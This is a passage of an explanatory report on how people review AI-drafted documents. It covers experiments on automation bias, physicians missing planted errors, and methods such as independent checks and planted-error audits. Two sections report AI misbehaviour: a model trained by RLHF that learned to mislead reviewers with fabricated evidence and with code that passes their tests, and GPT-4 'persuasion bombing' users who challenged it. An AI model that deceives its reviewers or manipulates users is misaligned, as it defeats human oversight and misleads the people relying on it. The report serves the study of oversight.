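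The 2025 preprint reports conflicting results on how this affected accuracy. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 68% when people had to type a correction and 66% when they did not, a statistically significant difference. A regression that adjusts for factors such as age and attitudes shows no change. The two results disagree only about a difference of two percentage points, and neither conflicts with the finding that more errors got through. As a hypothetical example, suppose the typing requirement lowers the detection rate from 68% to 65% and the share of correct figures that people wrongly reject from 36% to 28%. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, accuracy rises from 66% to 68% even though more errors get through.

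A source check should therefore be judged by missed errors rather than accuracy, because a missed error goes into the finished document, whereas a false alarm only makes someone look at the table again. The journal version, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), retains the finding that people accepted more incorrect suggestions when they had to type a value to flag one.

The chance of a bonus made no clear difference. Half the participants could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. An average participant could expect only 7.5 pence from this, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger incentives. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already trying as hard as they could. The second explanation fits the rule-breaking figures, because more effort would not have helped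 someone who didn't understand the rule.

No participants read the tables without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses came from automation bias and how many would have happened anyway. The participants were also crowdworkers with no particular reason to know about emissions accounting.

### Twenty physicians and eighteen draft replies

Professionals did considerably worse in a smaller experiment that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, separately from the scribe test described earlier. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Each of the four was missed by at least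 13 of the 20 physicians. The average physician missed two thirds of them, and only one dealt with all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice on stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Five of the 20 physicians caught the fourth error.

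For the clot and the sick child, the evidence was in the patient's message, which the physicians had in front of them along with the draft. Checking the drug name and the vaccination advice takes either a reference or a good memory, and neither account of the study mentions a patient chart or a guideline that the physicians could open. It would be fairest to treat the drug name and the vaccination advice as tests of what physicians notice unaided, and the clot and the sick child as closer to a source check.

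Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of all the physicians must have edited the draft and still left the error in. The scribe vendor at UC Davis could report how many words physicians changed, but that count is weak evidence that they checked a note for errors, because the edits may have been to its tone.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A simulation with twenty participants is too small to give a precise detection rate, and no patient would have been harmed by a careless review. But the misses were not limited to a few inattentive physicians, and practising doctors can presumably recognise ketoacidosis.

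### Confident wording and longer explanations

The prose itself may be one reason reviewers miss errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how wording changes people's belief in an answer. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were multiple choice, from subjects such as physics, and others were trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

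The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from its internal probabilities, to see how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. They used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants, who had only the explanation, scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to the participants.

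A second experiment varied the wording. Each explanation began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in one of three lengths. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine and gave no reasons. People believed answers more when the wording was more confident. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

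So people respond sensibly when a model expresses doubt. Long explanations are more of a problem, because a wrong answer can have one as easily as a right answer can. A reviewer who is reassured by a draft's reasons without checking them is making the same mistake as these participants.

Steyvers and colleagues gave their participants no source record and told the trivia group not to look anything up. The participants were reviewing form, on subjects they mostly didn't know. Confident wording may not have the same effect on someone with the record open. "The rate was 6.1" and "the rate was probably 6.1" are equally easy to compare with a register. If wording affects a source check, it may do so earlier, when the reviewer decides which sentences to look up.

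### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did give their reviewers the source. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to predict people's ratings of a model's answers, then adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound right, the first model can learn to produce such answers. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this happens when nobody intends it.

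Researchers trained a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged answers from before and after the training. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. In a parallel test, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

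| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval from people judging similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate, but reviewers approved more of them. In the first row's experiment, reviewers ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers they saw, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

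After training, the model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Before training, it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the flaw in its argument. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. A reviewer who looked up such a fragment would find it, much as a reviewer of the Harrow Vale draft would find a 30% figure in Larsen and Obi's paper.

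The programming results were similar. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all the test cases the students wrote, while those from the untrained model tended to fail the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's, but only the trained model's program got past the reviewer. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it misled people far less often, so the reward probably caused the problem rather than the extra training itself.

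This evidence shows that the mechanism can operate, but the models were tiny compared with those people now use for drafting, so we can infer little about current products from the percentages.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the training changed the arguments' content as well as how they sounded. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes, so reviewers had the source record open but couldn't go through it properly.

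Confident wording is a popular explanation for why people miss AI errors, but it is among the less well tested. None of the experiments above varied only the wording while giving reviewers the record and enough time to use it. Beck and colleagues supplied the record but used the same flat sentence throughout. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the literature on AI in medical diagnosis up to August 2026 in *Augmentation or erosion?* and considered it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

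### Trust, and where it comes from

Another common explanation is that a run of correct outputs makes the reviewer less careful. People usually cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

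| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, even though the radiologists could inspect the image the whole time. But the experiment doesn't show that the ten correct suggestions caused it, because every radiologist saw them and there was no comparison group that didn't. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping.

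Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three correct figures first and the other half three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the remaining seven figures, which counts against the idea that people quickly form an impression of an AI's reliability and then stick to it.

Three tables may be too few, though, and an early error can lower someone's trust only if they notice it. The tasks also differ in what a doubtful reviewer can do. A participant who distrusted an emissions figure could usually find the right cell, whereas a radiologist who distrusted a rating still had to make a difficult judgment. The radiologists may well have relied on the machine more for that reason, regardless of its earlier outputs.

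In Beck's experiment, participants who already had a lower opinion of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, in what looked like an unrelated survey. The journal version reports that these attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic did. Participants who had skipped the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts.

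These results are not a strong reason to give all the reviewing to sceptics. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, and the test favoured people who tend to reject. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting every one without looking would have scored 57%, while accepting every one would have scored 43%. In a report where three figures in a hundred are wrong, rejecting figures out of habit would produce mostly false alarms. The researchers also didn't assign people's attitudes, so making a person more sceptical might not make them a better checker.

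The problem also occurs with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent under either label. Automation bias may partly be the ordinary tendency to follow advice when unsure.

Knowing about the problem doesn't reliably prevent it either. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with access to a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect of the errors, but it didn't eliminate it.

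### When most of the text is right

The physicians in Biro's study read 14 sound drafts along with the four bad ones. Medical Economics quotes the researchers as suggesting that the sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, since people grow more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. If that is right, better AI would make its remaining errors harder to catch, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for a week may stop looking.

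The suggestion is reasonable, but the study can't test it because all 20 physicians saw the same mix. Beck and colleagues varied the number of errors by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, but participants were shown either four or seven errors in ten tables, and neither is rare. The other experiments with planted errors also had far more errors than a reviewer would normally see: three in six for the physicians with AI training, 12 in 40 for Dratsch and four in 18 for Biro. At UC Davis, about one draft in 19 had an error that the physicians rated as seriously harmful.

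It is hard to know whether these tests overstate or understate how well people catch errors at work. If rarity dulls attention, people catch a smaller share of errors at work, where errors are rarer, than they do in the tests. But a radiologist signing a real report has a patient to think about, which the volunteers did not, and may check more carefully. Sánchez makes the related point that the mammography study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening.

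The detection rates also shouldn't be used directly to estimate how many errors a real review leaves behind. They are better for comparing kinds of error within one experiment.

### Knowledge of the subject

In Dratsch's experiment, experience helped radiologists mainly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was correct, they scored between 79.7% and 82.3% whatever their experience, so a hospital that monitored them with an AI that was usually right would have seen no reason to prefer the senior ones. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

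People without subject knowledge have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice part of Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases, so overruling it did not improve accuracy. The emissions test also suggests that subject knowledge matters, since scores were low on the two tables that required an understanding of the rules.

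Reviewers need to know the particular record as well as the field. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' notes. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate, but the cardiology note recorded it as severe. Even an expert cardiologist could not find this error from the summary alone, because many patients do have moderate stenosis. A reviewer has to check the note to find it, and needs enough medical knowledge to see that the difference matters.

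By contrast, the physicians who missed the ketoacidosis almost certainly knew enough to catch it, and they had the child's symptoms, but the draft attributed those symptoms to a common, harmless condition. Medical Economics lists several possible reasons for such misses, including overwork and a failure to consider other diagnoses once the AI's seems plausible. The study did not distinguish between these reasons.

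### Time pressure

The experiments here give only mixed support for the idea that reviewers need more time, though professional document reviewers often say they do and may be right. None of the experiments assigned some reviewers more time than others. Beck and colleagues mention research by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide, as one would expect.

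In Beck's data, people who spent longer on the task were not noticeably more accurate in a simple comparison. After adjustment for age, attitudes and other factors, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This could mean that spending more time helps people catch errors, or that cautious people tend to work more slowly.

Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one. They would probably have spent longer on the wrong figures if those had struck them as odd, so it seems that a wrong number usually feels just like a right one to someone reading it. This is a problem for any instruction to look more closely at whatever seems off, such as the one in the Australian guidance.

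Extra effort didn't prevent errors by the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study either. With the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more test cases, but made more wrong judgments. The extra time went into checks that the bad programs could pass. The people judging answers about passages, however, used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and half an hour would quite possibly have changed their results.

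### Errors that are not on the page

If Biro's point about the scribes is right, and readers have to recall what is missing unprompted, omissions should be the hardest errors to catch. The replies to patients support this only weakly. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed each of the other errors, including the misspelled drug, and a difference of two physicians could easily be chance.

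The best evidence comes from a small breast-screening study that Sánchez reviews. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations, both with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. When they worked without the AI, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers it had failed to mark, compared with 39% when they used it.

Unlike Beck and Dratsch, this study includes a comparison with unaided work, so we can attribute the drop to the AI with some confidence. The AI left those cancers unmarked but made no false statement about them, and readers who could find most of them on their own no longer did. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately filled the test with the AI's mistakes.

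Drafts may well affect reviewers in a similar way to marks on a mammogram. A draft gives the reviewer a list of things to check. At Harrow Vale, a reviewer who works through the draft's five claims looks up the falls per thousand bed days and the start date of the rounds, but nothing in the draft leads them to the column on serious injuries. Without the draft, they might have read the register from left to right and come across that column.

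Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but they did not test this. In their physicians' written comments on 147 summaries, the analysts counted 46 mentions of missing information and only five of hallucinated or erroneous content. Some physicians pointed out that the summary left out a fact from one of the notes, for example that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. So physicians do find omissions, at least when they have the notes to hand and are asked for criticism.

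The tool was an early version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, and newer models may leave out less. The counts also don't show how well the physicians did, because nobody had planted the omissions or listed them independently. The 46 omissions could be most of what was missing or a small part of it.

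## Which ways of reviewing catch more errors?

Most of the reviewers in those experiments had the evidence in front of them and still missed errors, so telling people to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Organisations can also change how the review works. Much of the evidence on other ways of reviewing comes from older research on people checking other people's work.

### Working out the answer first

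In an independent check at Harrow Vale, a colleague would ask the reviewer for the falls per 1,000 bed days in 2023 without showing them the draft's figure. The reviewer would write down 5.3 from the register before seeing the draft's 6.1, so the 6.1 in another row could not mislead them. Beck and colleagues found that people flag fewer errors when flagging takes extra typing. Here it takes none, because the reviewer has to write down a value whether or not the draft is correct.

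Medical researchers have long used double extraction for systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the studies on a question. Two people separately copy figures from each study into a form, then settle their differences. Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, requires this for outcome data. It takes less work to have one person fill in the form and another check it against the study. This is closer to reviewing an AI draft, because the second person sees the first person's answers before checking the study.

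Studies disagree on how much double extraction helps. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a study by Buscemi and colleagues that used 30 trials to compare double extraction with single extraction checked by a second person. Double extraction produced fewer errors, with a reported difference of 21.7%, but took 49 minutes longer on average. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* recommends double extraction because a single extractor makes 21% more errors. If that figure comes from Buscemi, it omits the important detail that a second person checked the single extractor's form.

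A randomised trial found almost no difference in error rates between double extraction and having a second person check the first person's work. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues had each of 26 pairs of people extract data from six studies, using double extraction for two and checking for the other four. Errors affected 17% of items with double extraction and 17% to 18% with checking. The trial's later journal report gives 15% for double extraction and 16% to 17% for checking, which puts double extraction slightly ahead. Double extraction took 142 minutes per study and checking about 90, or roughly 70 and 45 seconds per item on a typical form of 121 items.

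Both methods left about one item in six wrong when compared with the investigators' own extraction. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) also found that many errors remained after double-checking. Among 100 postgraduate students, double-checking lowered the error rate, counted by study, from about 65% to 45% for drug trials and from about 60% to 40% for other trials.

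In Buscemi's comparison, the errors barely changed the reviews' combined results, presumably because averaging over many studies dilutes a single mistake. When a board paper reports one fall rate for 2023, there is no averaging to dilute an error in that figure.

In these trials, people checked other people's work, and an AI draft may influence a checker more than a colleague's form does. In the breast-screening study described earlier, readers working without the AI found far more of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers working with it. This is indirect evidence that independent checks may help more with AI output than these trials suggest.

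In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared human-only extraction with extraction by Anthropic's Claude that a person then verified, across six ongoing reviews. The study's preprint reports that the two methods agreed on 77.2% of items. Looking up only the other 22.8% could save a reviewer time, but agreement doesn't prove that the values are right. The study also compared whole workflows, so it can't isolate the effect of seeing the AI's answer first.

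The main drawback of an independent check is that someone has to do the work the AI was supposed to save. It suits a few important values that answer a clear question, such as a rate or a dose, but not quotations, because a reviewer can't tell from a transcript which sentence a draft will quote.

To catch omissions, reviewers can adapt the method by listing what the document should contain before they open the draft. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), a case study from August 2026, reports that patient characteristics had the fewest incorrect entries of any type of data extracted, at 8.9%, but the most missing ones, at 17.9%. A reviewer who checked only the filled-in cells would have thought the AI did best on patient characteristics.

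### Links to the source passage

Some tools link each claim to its source passage so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool from the Australian research agency CSIRO. A researcher uploads a set of papers and names the columns of the table they want, such as plant and insect pest, and a language model fills in the rows.

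SCILIRE compares each cell with the text of the paper by fuzzy string matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. It displays the strength of the match. On request, it finds the three paragraphs that share the most relevant words with the cell and puts the matching words in bold. The researcher can also open the original PDF.

This matching is better at exposing fabrication than misrepresentation. In the Harrow Vale register, "6.1" would match even though it belongs to the wrong year. A correct total that the model added up from separate figures might match nothing. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of automated fact-checking, makes the general point that text can closely resemble its source and still be factually wrong.

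SCILIRE can also use a language model to find the supporting paragraph. The model is instructed to find the paragraph showing that the value is what the table gives, which presupposes that the value is right. A more neutral instruction would be to find what the paper reports for that item, including any passage that conflicts with the table.

Bölücü and colleagues followed four groups of scientists who used SCILIRE on their own projects. After each round, the software used the scientists' corrections as examples for the model. The table compares the first and last rounds of this pilot phase.

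| Field | Values edited, first and last round | Minutes per paper, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 30%, 20% | 6, 7 |
| Environmental studies | 35%, 3% | 13, 3 |
| Biochemistry | 7%, 5% | 11, 3 |
| Medical manufacturing | 12%, 25% | 6, 9 |

According to the paper's text, edits and time both fell in three of the four cases, but its table shows this for only two. In agriculture, time rose slightly.

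Fewer edits could mean the model had improved, and benchmark tests in the same paper showed that corrected examples help. They could also mean the scientists had started to trust the table and were looking less closely. Someone would have to count the errors that remained after the review to tell these explanations apart.

Saldanha and colleagues' trial counted errors and also tested whether links to the source help. In the Data Abstraction Assistant, the first person to extract the data can link each value to its exact place in the article by putting a flag there. Checkers with these flags had errors in 18% of items, compared with 17% for checkers without them, and both groups took about 90 minutes. The hand-placed links therefore made no measurable difference to accuracy.

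The result on time may not apply to AI tools, because the 90 minutes included placing the flags, which software can do automatically. Elicit, a company that sells an AI tool for research, advertises that each extracted value is one click from its source, so that checking doesn't cancel out the time saved. That is plausible, but reviewers who check faster don't necessarily catch more errors.

Links can also do harm if nobody opens them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references and found them wrong. An organisation that uses source links should therefore record which ones the reviewer opened, since a link alone is closer to good presentation than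 to a source check.

### Listening to the recording

For a clinic note, the source record may be an audio recording. A widely repeated figure seems to show that human review works very well for such notes. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record*, a review of AI scribes for dentists, that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%.

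The figure comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues' *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018). They studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including through billing or legal disputes.

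| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes, not of errors. The transcriptionists made most of the improvement, cutting the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then roughly halved the number that remained. The transcriptionists evidently worked with the audio, because they left blanks where they could not make out the recording. Zhou and colleagues say the physicians reviewed and signed the text but do not mention them replaying the audio. Half the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours.

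Some physicians seem to have barely looked at the notes they signed. Sixteen signed notes still contained question marks that transcriptionists had left for the physicians to fill in, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note listed oxycodone every four hours for pain. The physician had dictated "PRN" (only as needed), but the software dropped it and neither reviewer restored it.

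The physicians' share of the work is the better guide for AI scribes, because a doctor who uses one usually has no transcriptionist. The comparison is still rough, because a dictation should match the recording word for word, while a scribe writes a summary and has to leave things out. The physicians in Zhou's study also received text that someone had already corrected, so the remaining errors may have been harder to find.

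Replaying the audio doesn't guarantee that a listener catches every error either. Zhou's team replayed each recording at different speeds to produce a correct transcript, and two people then marked the errors in each version of the notes. In a test set of 33 notes, they found 329 errors between them, but both found only 171 of these. Most of the errors that only one of them found were small changes to ordinary words.

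Listening also takes time. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, and replaying a 15-minute consultation in full would take 15 more. A practical compromise is to replay only the passages on drugs, doses, allergies and plans, if the recording still exists. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep audio and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but reviewers can't check a note against the source once the recording and transcript are gone.

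### Automatic reference checkers

Software can look up every reference in a document far faster than a person and flag those it can't find. A basic checker matches only titles, as Zhao and colleagues' software did. A better checker also compares the authors, year, volume and pages, which would have caught the *Soundview Elite* error in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion.

A person then has to check the flagged references, because most may be false alarms. In Zhao and colleagues' study, about 15 per 1,000 references remained unmatched after the second search, but in three of the four collections the researchers attributed only about two to four per 1,000 to AI. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison is approximate.

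To clear a flag, the reviewer should look for the work in the journal's contents list for the stated volume or on the author's publication page, rather than rely on a search result.

Someone still has to read the paper to catch a misrepresentation such as the Larsen and Obi citation, and reviewers should use the time saved by the automatic search for that reading. If they skip it because the search result is clean, the document may end up with more misrepresentations than if they hadn't used the tool.

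### Asking the model to defend its answer

A reviewer who doubts a claim can ask the model whether it is sure. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports on a study of 72 people at the Boston Consulting Group who tried this with GPT-4. They were analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

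When consultants questioned an answer, the model typically added statistics and other information to support it. If they pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the original conclusion. After still more questions, the replies combined claims of credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

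Accounts differ on whether there were 72 or 244 participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Both figures could be right if 244 consultants took part and 72 tried to validate the output.

The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, but Walsh doesn't report how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of those replies. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model may withdraw an answer more readily. That would not make the method reliable, since a model that withdraws answers when challenged may also withdraw correct ones. Either way, the model's response to doubt doesn't show the reviewer what the source record contains.

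Some questions to the model are still useful. The answer to "Which row of which table did this come from?" gives the reviewer a record to check the claim against. Walsh similarly reports the advice to check facts outside the chat.

### A second AI as checker

A second model can extract the values again without seeing the first model's answers, and a person can then check the values on which they disagree. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, reports that single models extract data from studies with about 80% accuracy. When GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed on a value, it was right 94% of the time. About one agreed value in 17 was still wrong, and a person who checked only disagreements would miss these errors.

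The same review reports that using both models lowered the hallucination rate from about 2.5% to 0.25%. If the two models hallucinated independently, both would do so on the same item only about 0.06% of the time (0.025 × 0.025). The reported rate is about four times that, which suggests that models tend to hallucinate on the same items, though this depends on how the researchers counted hallucinations.

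A person and a model may share fewer blind spots. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared data extracted by Elicit and ChatGPT with data extracted by two people. The tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision (the share of their entries that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct entries that they found). The tools made up seven entries, or 4% of the data. The researchers suggest that one person and one AI each extract the data, and that a second person then reconciles the two versions. On these figures, the versions would differ on perhaps one item in ten because the AI was wrong. Resolving these differences takes time, but the reconciler can do it by checking the paper.

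The other approach is to give the second model the draft and the source record and ask it to judge the draft. Judging by the small samples clinicians checked, the models in Fox and colleagues' scribe audit raised few false alarms under the strict instruction but probably missed many errors, particularly omissions. Under the lenient instruction, they flagged far more possible errors, which someone would have had to sort through.

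A single accuracy figure can hide this trade-off. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, 30 of them wrong. An AI checker catches 24 of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones, or about 49. It is right on about 94.5% of the claims, while a program that approves everything is right on 97%. Rahman and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one kind of answer is much more common than the other. Anyone buying an AI checker should ask separately how many wrong claims it misses and how many correct ones it flags, and on what kind of text.

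Walsh recommends "judge agents", AI systems that criticise other AI systems' outputs, as a defence against persuasive replies. The consultants' experiment tested only people, so it isn't evidence that judge agents work. A second model may also approve a wrong answer because it is well argued. Software tests and formal proofs avoid this problem, but few claims in a report can be checked with either.

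### Planting known errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in some of the drafts they check. It keeps a list of the planted errors, counts how many the reviewers find, and removes the rest before anyone uses the document. It is safer to plant errors only in copies, especially with patient records, where a false allergy that someone forgot to remove could hurt a patient.

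The planted errors should resemble those the AI makes. For the Harrow Vale report, they might include a real figure from the wrong year, a citation that overstates a finding, an altered quotation and a deleted warning. If the only planted errors are misspellings and impossible numbers, reviewers can score well by reading only for form. Reporting the detection rate for each type of error also makes sense, because the rates differed so much in the emissions experiment.

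The result can also help estimate how many real errors remain. In a made-up example, reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, along with 35 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to find, the drafts contained about 50 (35 ÷ 0.7), and about 15 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave between about 5 and 40 real errors.

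Organisations that don't want to plant errors can estimate how many their reviewers miss by having two people check the same text separately and comparing their findings. Zhou's two annotators found the same 171 errors, and 158 more were found by only one of them. If those 158 were split evenly, each annotator found 250 errors and caught 68% of what the other caught. If each also caught 68% of all the errors, there were about 365 in total, including about 36 that neither annotator found. These estimates are probably too low, because errors that are hard for one person to find tend to be hard for the other as well.

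Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, which would help if Biro's colleagues are right that long runs of sound drafts make people complacent. The experiments described here did not test this. Reviewers may work harder when they expect a test, so the measured rate could be better than their usual one.

### Giving the check to someone else

The person who prompted the AI and edited its draft has a stake in the result and has already read the model's arguments. A colleague who receives only the finished text and the source records would not have seen those arguments, and this would have been true in the consulting study.

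Some evidence suggests that separate checkers do well, but none of the evidence here isolates the effect of separation. In Zhou's study, transcriptionists corrected far more errors than the physicians who had dictated the notes. But the transcriptionists also got the text first, used the audio, and had editing as their job, so separation may not be the reason. Opposing lawyers found the errors that Sullivan & Cromwell's own reviewers had missed in the firm's motion, but those lawyers had a strong incentive to look.

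Having someone other than the author review a note takes a second person's time, and that person knows only what is in the records, while the author may remember things that never got into them. In Zhou's study, the physicians added information to 59 of the 217 notes before signing, which a transcriptionist could hardly have done. For a clinic note, it is probably best for someone else to check it against the recording and for the doctor to then read it and add anything the recording lacks.

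### The methods compared

| Method | Errors it catches | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Wrong values; omissions if the reviewer lists the expected content first | Moderate for people checking people, with mixed results; indirect for AI drafts | High: 52 more minutes per study than plain checking in Saldanha and colleagues' trial |
| Links to the source passage | Fabrication; misrepresentation only if the reviewer opens and reads the passage | One randomised trial of hand-placed links, which found no gain in accuracy | Low once software places the links |
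| Checking against the recording | Wrong, invented and missing content that someone spoke aloud | Moderate for dictation, from Zhou and colleagues; weaker for AI summaries | High, unless the reviewer replays only selected passages |
| Reference checker, then a person | Non-existent works and wrong citation details; rarely misrepresentation | Indirect, from large-scale searches of published references | Low for the search; some time to clear false alarms |
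| Asking the model to defend its answer | None reliably | One study of GPT-4's replies, with no count of people misled | Low, but it can waste time and add false confidence |
| Second AI | Wrong values and fabrication; omissions less often | Moderate for data extraction, mostly with older models; small samples for AI verdicts | Low to run; time to sort the flags |
| Planted errors | None directly; measures which types reviewers miss | Well established in experiments; little evidence here on routine use | Moderate: someone must write, track and remove the errors |
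| Separate checker | Any type, depending on the records available | Weak: suggestive comparisons only | A second person's time |

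## How much of a document has to be checked?

Most methods of catching errors take a reviewer's time, so few organisations will apply them to every claim. An organisation can use simple arithmetic to work out how many wrong claims a partial check is likely to leave in a document.

### The residual error formula

Take a report with 200 claims, 6 of them wrong. A reviewer source-checks 40 claims picked at random, so coverage is 20%. On average those 40 claims include 20% of the wrong ones, or 1.2. The reviewer won't notice all of them. At a detection rate of 77%, roughly what people managed in the emissions experiment with real numbers from the wrong cell, the reviewer catches 0.9 and about 5.1 wrong claims remain. In general:

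> residual error = wrong claims × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

| Coverage | Detection rate | Wrong claims caught | Wrong claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 4.6 | 1.4 |
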